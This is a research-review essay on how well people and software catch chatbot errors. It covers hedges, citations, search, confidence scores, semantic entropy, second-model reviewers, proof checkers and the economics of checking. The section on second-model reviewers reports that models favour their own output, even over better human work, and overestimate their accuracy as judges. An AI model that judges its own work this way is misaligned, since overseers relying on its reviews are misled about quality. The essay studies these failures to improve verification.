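A developer could make a model hedge every answer. That would put a warning on every error, but also on every correct answer, and readers would discard some of those. Let $g$ be the increase in wrong answers that readers reject because of a hedge, $l$ the increase in right answers that they reject, and $p$ the model's error rate. If rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one, as it does with yes-or-no questions, hedging everything raises the share of correct final answers only when

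$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges raised the rejection of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0 points. At those rates, hedging every answer would lead readers to reject more additional wrong answers than right ones only if the model were wrong more than 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised the two rejection rates by 15.2 and 11.7 points, for a threshold of 43%. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the additional right answers rejected would outnumber the additional wrong ones by about 2 per 100 answers with first-person hedges and about 9 with impersonal ones.

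The calculation treats acting on a wrong answer and discarding a right one as equally harmful. If acting on a wrong answer did five times as much harm, the thresholds would fall to about 7% and 13%, and hedging every answer could make sense for some medical or financial questions. These figures are rough because they rest on small differences in one experiment in which only half of the answers had hedges.

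In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) also found that low-confidence and poorly calibrated recommendations led people to reject accurate AI suggestions. People rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high. These ratings, and people's lower intention to use an AI that says "I'm not sure", give developers a commercial reason to avoid hedges even where they would help.

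Readers might also stop noticing hedges if every answer has one. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out. In the bilingual study, the same people discounted hedges more in Japanese, where hedging is more common, than in English. This hints that people discount hedges they see often, but it is a difference between languages, not a change over time.

A hedge can also fail to warn readers if they attribute it to something other than doubt about the answer. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty, most thought it had trouble answering the question, but a few suggested that it was trying to avoid liability or that its makers had restricted medical advice. Someone who attributes a hedge to liability or restrictions has little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other, and a model that hedged every medical answer would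 give more people grounds to see its hedges this way.

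## Whether sources, web search and explanations help people catch errors

A hedge tells readers that an answer may be wrong but gives them nothing to check it against. Most chatbot answers also come with an explanation, some come with links to sources, and users can search the web themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately. (Kim also led the experiment on hedged medical answers.)

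### Explanations and links

The 308 participants, all in the United States, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question they saw a response from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. The responses covered every combination of three features: a right or wrong answer, an explanation or none, and three links or none. Participants could open the links but were told not to search for themselves. They didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time.

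The last column below gives $d'$, calculated from the other two. It is positive when people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

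Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links helped people tell the two apart, since they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but a $d'$ of 0.15 is still close to guessing.

Chatbots normally explain their answers, and adding links to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77% while barely changing acceptance of right ones. Links alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers further, to 68%, but people also accepted fewer right answers. With Theta, people got slightly more final answers right with links alone (52.6%) than with both links and an explanation (51.5%). If they behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, they would get 74% right with both, 72% with only an explanation and 69% with only links.

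Explanations also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 47% when the answer came with links and 28% when it came with an explanation.

Giving a chatbot follow-up prompts may not help much. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". The participants submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

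### How often people opened the links

In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. People opened a link for about 26% of the responses that had any. They opened links about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong, so they don't seem to have been reacting to signs of an error.

| Links | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
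|---|---|---|
| None provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Provided, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Provided, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who opened none. People chose whether to open links, so some of the difference in accuracy between the two groups may reflect how careful they were rather than what they read.

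Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were none. This is risky, because chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Kim and colleagues warn that such links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but they didn't test any bad links.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

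Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In the loan example, a month-by-month table of the remaining debt would let the man check the monthly payment, because the last line should be zero. With payments of $261.82, it would show about $1,082 still owing. (This assumes that the chatbot calculates the table properly and doesn't invent one that ends in zero.)

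Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. This is often true of factual answers, because the explanation mainly adds more facts to look up.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations were easy to check because they contradicted the answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so the questions may account for part of the difference. Such contradictions may become rarer, since Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

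Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it. This may be why people miss even errors they could check. On this view, an explanation shouldn't reduce overreliance if following it takes as much effort as doing the task. In some earlier experiments, for example, reading the AI's argument about a passage took about as much effort as reading the passage.

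In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, which take much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this overreliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

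A maze is an unusually favourable case, because following a route to the exit is much quicker than finding one. Few questions that people ask chatbots have answers so much easier to check than to produce. But the theory fits the results for Theta, whose explanations mostly gave people more to read without making the answer easier to check. It also fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answer.

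### What searching adds

Web search gives people evidence that the model didn't write. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used 560 new participants to follow up Nahar's earlier experiment on subtle and obvious fabrications. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to search for themselves. Everyone rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5.

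| What people had | Right answers | Subtly wrong | Obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches lowered the ratings of wrong answers by about the same amount, but only people who searched for themselves also rated right answers higher. The gap between the ratings of right and subtly wrong answers was 0.32 points without search, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches.

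People still rated the subtly wrong answers about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues also found that people with search results rated the model itself lower (about 3.3, against 3.55 without them). This may give developers a commercial reason not to make checking too prominent, as with hedges.

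*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Modulo Research, gave people harder questions and much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. They knew GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

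The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. The odds they gave its answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. But their final answers were 74% correct, slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. For every 100 questions, the right answers they abandoned must have outnumbered the wrong ones they corrected by about one.

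The paper's other experiment measured how much people's confidence in wrong answers rose after a conversation rather than a search. In it, 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. With the average change, someone who began by giving the model's answer a 50% chance of being right would have ended at about 69% when it was wrong and 82% when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Such support is easy to find because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. The man with the loan could confirm that the interest part of each instalment shrinks over time, and then feel surer that $261.82 was correct.

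Whether a search turns up the right answer probably matters too. Nahar's search results nearly always contained it, while Recchia and colleagues had written or reworded their questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact text. Participants therefore had to find the relevant rule or definition and apply it. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were 73% correct, so the questions were hard to research even without the AI. The best two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, but ten people are too few to show that seeing those answers lowered scores.

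Two attempts to improve the freelancers' research also failed. Half of the 106 freelancers received a list of questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its own answer, and they were 73% correct. Experts thought only about 40% of those questions were likely to help. Thirty-nine of the freelancers were also offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they scored about the same as the rest, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. In the maze studies, by contrast, payment reduced overreliance. A reward can persuade people to check, but it doesn't help much if they can't find or interpret the evidence.

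Showing people arguments for both sides showed more promise. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. They moved less towards the answer the model favoured than the others did, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more on their initial guesses.

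### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

A general warning is the easiest way to encourage checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to how often they took its advice. Blanchard and colleagues consider targeted warnings more promising. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. However, somebody has to know where the model fails, and this may be getting more difficult, since Mollick observes that the newest models' weak spots are harder to describe.

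Highlighting can point to the doubtful part of a particular answer. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people choose between two cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong information. When the tool marked certain measurements as low-confidence, people searched more. Searching more is better than simply distrusting the answer, although it doesn't guarantee that people find the error. Blanchard and colleagues note that people in this research found AI search more satisfying than traditional search even when it led to less accurate decisions.

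Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, directly compared a warning, highlighting and implicit answers. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. One group saw it unchanged, and another saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third group saw it with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

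| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice resisted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With reminder | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| With answer unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Highlighting made people resist wrong advice 18 percentage points more often but follow right advice 14 points less often. If only 10% of the advice that people disagreed with were wrong, then in every 100 disagreements they would resist about 2 more pieces of wrong advice and follow about 13 fewer pieces of right advice. Leaving the answer unstated had a better ratio, with people resisting wrong advice 19 points more often and following right advice 8 points less often. The drops in following right advice in this task could be due to chance, because each group was small.

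The reminder was the only method that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. But this is weak evidence that reminders work in general, because the result rested on two questions per person and the final scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The reminder also gave no clear benefit in a second task, where the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, which could help explain why their result differs from Kıyak's.

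The bean task showed more clearly the drawback of hiding the answer. The researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so participants had to do it themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Many seem to have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort, as the theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict.

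In the logic task, people's confidence rose more after they followed wrong advice or ignored right advice than after they judged the advice correctly. Someone who stops checking when they feel confident will therefore tend to stop after making a mistake.

### Confidence in one's own checking

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* looked at how well people think they can check AI answers. In it, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at one German institute three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four maths problems of increasing difficulty. Participants could use ChatGPT, and those who did reported whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

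As the problems got harder, the share of correct answers fell from 95.2% to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%. In the last survey, participants' confidence that they could prove a solution correct was 68.1%. On the hardest problem, their belief that the solution was correct exceeded accuracy by 34.6 points. Their confidence that they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than that belief, so some people seem to have recognised that they were trusting an answer they couldn't verify.

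Hümmer and colleagues didn't test how well people verify solutions, so their data can't establish their conclusion that the bottleneck has moved from producing solutions to verifying them. They compared people's ratings of their own ability to prove a solution with the accuracy of the answers submitted. Only ChatGPT users gave those ratings, so the ratings and the accuracy figures may not cover the same people. The study also had no group without AI and only one problem at each level of difficulty, and each accuracy figure rests on little more than 20 answers. A proper test would give people solutions with known errors, record how sure they are of their checks, and count the errors they find.

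The share of participants who said they used AI to check whether something was correct also rose, from 52% in the first survey to 70% in the last.

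## Confidence scores and automatic checks

People who check a chatbot's answer by hand may run out of time or misread what they find, so it makes sense to let software do part of the checking. Software can score the model's confidence, compare several answers to the same question, search for evidence, check the answer with a second model or run a test. These methods catch different errors, but most only mark an answer as doubtful, and a person still has to find out whether it is wrong.

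### Token probabilities and the model's own verdict

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Longer answers have lower products just because they have more tokens, so software often uses an average instead, such as the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here.

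The model computes these numbers anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but not every provider releases them. If a provider doesn't, a developer can have an open model score the text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the open model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the answer.

A low score may also be unrelated to whether the answer is true. A model may put nearly all its probability on $281.82 but divide it among several ways of phrasing the answer, so each phrasing gets a low score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that RLHF and the settings for generating text often distort the probabilities. The method also misses false statements that the model learned well, because those get high scores.

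Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, or to show it its own answer and ask whether that answer is correct. Either takes one short extra request. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tried both on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025, which got 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions right. Token probabilities and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20 for token probabilities.

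When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on its own answers, Gemma marked 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones as correct. It therefore caught about a third of its errors, and roughly five in six of the answers it flagged were wrong. When it was allowed to answer again, its accuracy rose to 79.2%, but when it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about 28% to 40% of the time.

### Stated confidence in current models

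How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 5.7 points underconfident, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 29 points overconfident.

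In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer 41 questions from a folder of made-up financial and insurance documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less well calibrated in this test. When the folder held only the relevant documents, its confidence was at least 90 for every answer and averaged 98.5, but only 83% of its answers were right. With irrelevant documents added, the published confidence bands imply an AUC of about 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Fable 5, ignoring differences within a band.

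Across the six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong came with a confidence of 80 or more, but this fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring. These figures are rough because the grading software marked some correct answers as wrong, for example when a date was in an unexpected format.

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable ones. For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the selection, since choosing problems with high forecasts tends to favor those whose forecasts are too high.

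The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. Their AUC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems where it put its chance of success at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, though, the AUC could easily have been quite different.

Cheaper models can have much worse confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. In every family tested, larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

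A model can also act on its doubt by declining to answer. On Artificial Analysis' factual test, Claude Fable 5.2 still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest rate on the test among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Hallucination rates are not always shares of all questions, so the 4.2% isn't directly comparable to the roughly 12% of all questions that Fable 5.2 got wrong. In Sánchez's test, which gave no credit for declining, none of the six models ever declined.

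### Sampling several answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier detection methods that use this. SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks repeated answers for contradictions, and semantic entropy (2024) measures how widely their meanings vary.

To compute semantic entropy, software asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on, then sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Two answers usually belong together if each implies the other, which a small language model can judge. Suppose a chatbot gives these five answers about the loan:

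| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "$281.82" | A |
| "It comes to 281.82 dollars a month" | A |
| "You would pay $281.82 each month" | A |
| "$261.82" | B |
| "$310" | C |

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, each group's probability $p_k$ is its share of the answers, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 \approx 0.95$$

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and $\ln 5$, or 1.61, if they all differed. Grouping by meaning matters because all five are worded differently. Software that compared only the wording would give the maximum score even if every answer contained the same figure.

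The score describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.95 whether the user sees the correct $281.82 or the wrong $310. Hu and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty, which is spread over all the possible answers, from confidence that one specific answer is right. Each group's share could serve as a rough confidence score for its answer, which would be 60% for $281.82 and 20% for each of the others.

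Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. The $310 comes from charging interest on the full $12,000 for all four years, as if the man never repaid any of it. A model that always made this mistake would give $310 five times, and the entropy would be 0. Questions with several acceptable answers get a high score even when nothing is wrong.

Samples may also vary less than they should. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. If training has narrowed a model's answers in this way, agreement among them is weaker evidence that they are correct.

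How answers are grouped also affects the score. *OpenHalDet* (2026) groups them using a model that judges whether one text implies another. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose numerical similarity exceeds 0.75, a cut-off based on evaluation by native speakers. A grouping rule that works in English may need a different cut-off in another language.

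Generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one answer, plus the computation needed to compare them. The extra samples may not improve error detection much. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) computed a score from the token probabilities of a single answer and tested it with ten models on eight sets of questions. Its performance showed no statistically significant difference from that of methods that need several samples. AUCs were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so such scores are still far from perfectly separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

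Long answers are harder to check, because one false statement can make the next one more predictable. If a model has wrongly written that a scientist was born in Vienna, it may give her a Viennese school every time it continues the text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims, so a detector could flag the first claim in each run and still miss most of the unsupported claims.

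### Searching for support for each claim

Software can check a long answer claim by claim. A model splits the text into single statements and rewrites each to make sense alone, turning "She moved there in 1921" into a sentence with a name and a city. Software then searches the web or a set of documents for each statement, and a model checks whether the results support it. Unlike sampling, this can catch a mistake that the model that wrote the answer repeats every time.

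Chakrabarti used web checks of this kind to measure how errors build up in long answers. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he found web support for 75% of the claims on one set of topics but only 37% on another, which came from real chatbot conversations. Unsupported claims are not always false, and some of the difference may reflect how much the web contains about each topic.

On the first set, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and 28% were by the end. Someone who checks the first few sentences and finds them correct therefore learns less about the rest than they might think.

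An answer can also be right in the parts that look hardest and wrong elsewhere. While helping Sánchez write the paper, Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported statements about how the study worked. A single verdict on the whole reply could easily have missed them. Sánchez argues that each statement needs a link to evidence that a third party can open and compare with the statement.

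Claim-by-claim checking misses omissions and faulty conclusions drawn from true statements. It also works poorly for the loan, because no web page is likely to state the payment for that exact case. An answer with 30 claims needs about 30 searches and 30 judgements, so longer answers take more work to check.

False alarms also become more likely as answers get longer. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another. The chance that it wrongly flags at least one claim in an answer with 30 true ones is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%.

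The judging step makes mistakes even when the right answer is available. Sánchez had software reconsider answers that the original grader had marked as wrong. In a sample of 34 answers that the software re-marked as correct, blind human review rejected four of the changes. The software only had to compare each answer with a known solution. A full check also has to find the evidence, so it could be less accurate.

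### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check the first one's answer for mistakes, including the faulty reasoning and omissions that searches for individual claims tend to miss. A quick read is cheap, but a reviewer that repeats the research costs about as much as the original work. In Sánchez's test with the full folder, one attempt at a question cost between 29 and 81 cents, depending on the model.

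Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest why a different model may help. Gemma's $d'$ was 1.67 for its own errors, but 2.57 for plausible wrong answers that it hadn't written and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A model already rates its own error as the best answer, so the error is harder for it to recognise. A second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Models from different companies share some of them. In Sánchez's test, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 with the original grader and 0.21 after rescoring. If two models each get a share $p$ of questions wrong and the correlation between their errors is $\varphi$, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

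$$p + \varphi\,(1-p)$$

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong would be 10% with independent errors, 29% with a correlation of 0.21 and 49% with a correlation of 0.43. Comparing their answers would still expose some of the cases where both are wrong, because their wrong answers may differ. But a user who treats agreement between two chatbots as independent confirmation will be too confident.

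Models also tend to favour their own work. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* examined this in GPT-4 and two weaker models, and found that GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own text. A strong model may be right to prefer its own work, since that work may be better. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output even to better human work. They also tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks. A model with these habits won't reliably judge whether its work is ready to hand over.

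Using a stronger model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. In *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, Feng (2025) found that stronger models are better judges overall, but they overestimate their own accuracy and lose more accuracy as judges when they are wrong themselves. Some rewordings meant to hide who wrote the answers made the judges more accurate.

Most of an AI agent's work can still fall below standard after a second agent has reviewed it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests in which AI agents attempted freelance projects such as graphic design and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Human evaluators found that Fable 5 matched the professional's work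 on only 15.8% of projects. We can't tell how much the reviews helped without results for the same agents working without a critic.

### Tests and proof checkers

A test runs the output and compares the result with what should happen. For a program, this usually takes seconds once somebody has written the test. For the loan, a spreadsheet can add the interest and subtract each payment, and the debt should reach zero after 48 months. If the test is correct, a failure means that something is wrong. A pass covers only the cases tested, which is how faulty programs got past Wen and colleagues' evaluators. If a model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

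A proof checker such as Lean covers every case. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. False alarms here are correct proofs with missing steps, which Lean rejects until someone fills them in. Writing the formal version takes the most work, and Khaitan and colleagues' 13 files came to about 13,000 lines.

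A proof can be valid and still not settle the intended question. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced answers to 11 of the open conjectures, but two of the answers relied on mistakes in how the problems were written. One problem statement allowed a quantity $a$ to be zero, which made an equation impose no real condition. Lean correctly accepted both answers because they solved the problems as written, though not the ones the mathematicians had meant to ask.

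Khaitan and colleagues also checked the formal statements. One model translated each statement back into English, and a second compared the translation with the source. This caught two errors in an earlier draft, including a missing condition that could have made part of a theorem empty. The second model judged all 13 final statements faithful to the source, including those for the two flawed problems, because a faithful translation preserves any mistake in the original.

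Some of the harder proofs also assumed geometric facts that Lean's library couldn't yet express. These proofs are correct given those assumptions, so a reader has to know what they are. A non-expert can rely on Lean to check the steps of a proof, but will usually need a mathematician to say whether the theorem is the right one. Similarly, a calculator can confirm that payments of $281.82 repay the man's $12,000 loan at 6%, but not that 6% is the rate in his contract.

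### When a flag is right on average

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still mislead the person using it. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence score of 90%. It is right on 98% of geography questions and 74% of tax questions, and it gets twice as many geography questions as tax questions. Overall it is right 90% of the time, which matches the score. But someone who uses it only for tax will get 26 errors in every 100 answers instead of the 10 they expect. Developers can reduce this problem by testing calibration separately for each subject and language.

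A detector with good discrimination can also flag many correct answers, which a person then has to check. The next table covers a detector with an AUC of 0.76, the figure for Gemma's token probabilities, and a threshold set to catch 70% of errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, this detector will also flag about 32% of right answers. The table assumes that a person spends five minutes on each flagged answer, corrects 80% of the errors among them, and wrongly changes 5% of the right answers.

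| Per 1,000 answers | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 | 14 |
| Right answers flagged | 286 | 311 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 30 | 6 |
| Checking time per flagged error | 25 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Errors corrected | 56 | 11 |
| Right answers spoiled | 14 | 16 |

Using the detector takes less effort than checking every answer, which would take 50 minutes per error at the higher error rate and 250 minutes at the lower one. But when only 2% of answers are wrong, the person spends 27 hours checking flagged answers and ends up with slightly more errors than at the start. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more errors through.

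The last two rows depend on invented figures for the person's accuracy, but the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also did slightly worse after their research than if they had accepted every answer. Flags are more useful when the person can reliably settle them, for example by redoing a calculation or checking the original document, and can leave an answer alone when the check is inconclusive.

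## How much checking is worth paying for

Someone checking a model's work has to decide when to stop. The longer they search without finding an error, the less likely they are to find one in the next minute, because if there were an error, they would probably have found it already. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best stopping point with search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

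### When to stop looking

Let $q$ be the chance that a draft contains an error. If it does, assume that every further minute of looking gives the checker the same chance of finding the error, and that finding it takes $k$ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is then

$$1 - e^{-V/k}$$

With $k = 5$, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%.

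An error that the checker finds takes $R$ minutes to repair. One that escapes costs somebody $c$ minutes later on. The expected total for a draft is

$$V + q\,(1 - e^{-V/k})\,R + q\,e^{-V/k}\,c \;=\; V + qR + q\,(c-R)\,e^{-V/k}$$

A longer check raises the first term on the right and lowers the last. After $V$ minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is $q\,e^{-V/k}$. The checker has roughly a one in $k$ chance of finding that error in the next minute, and finding it saves $c - R$ minutes. The next minute is therefore worth spending as long as

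$$q\,e^{-V/k} \times \frac{c-R}{k} > 1$$

Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the same condition. Write $t = k/(c-R)$. The checker should stop once $q\,e^{-V/k}$ has fallen to $t$, which happens at

$$V = k \ln\frac{q}{t}$$

If $q$ is at or below $t$, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

If $k = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$ minutes, each escaped error loses ten hours, and the threshold $t$ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check lasts 12.3 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Checking, repairs and time lost to escaped errors then add up to an average of 18.3 minutes per draft, compared with 60 minutes without checking.

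### Why a better model saves time but lets through as many errors

| Error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% | 11.6 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

As the model's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the share of drafts sent out with errors stays the same. The checker always stops when the remaining chance of an error is 0.85%, because another minute of checking is then no longer worth the time. A better model only lets the checker reach that point sooner. Quality improves only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and the checker stops checking altogether.

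Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. If errors were serious enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 90% to 99% accuracy would save as much time as going from 99% to 99.9%.

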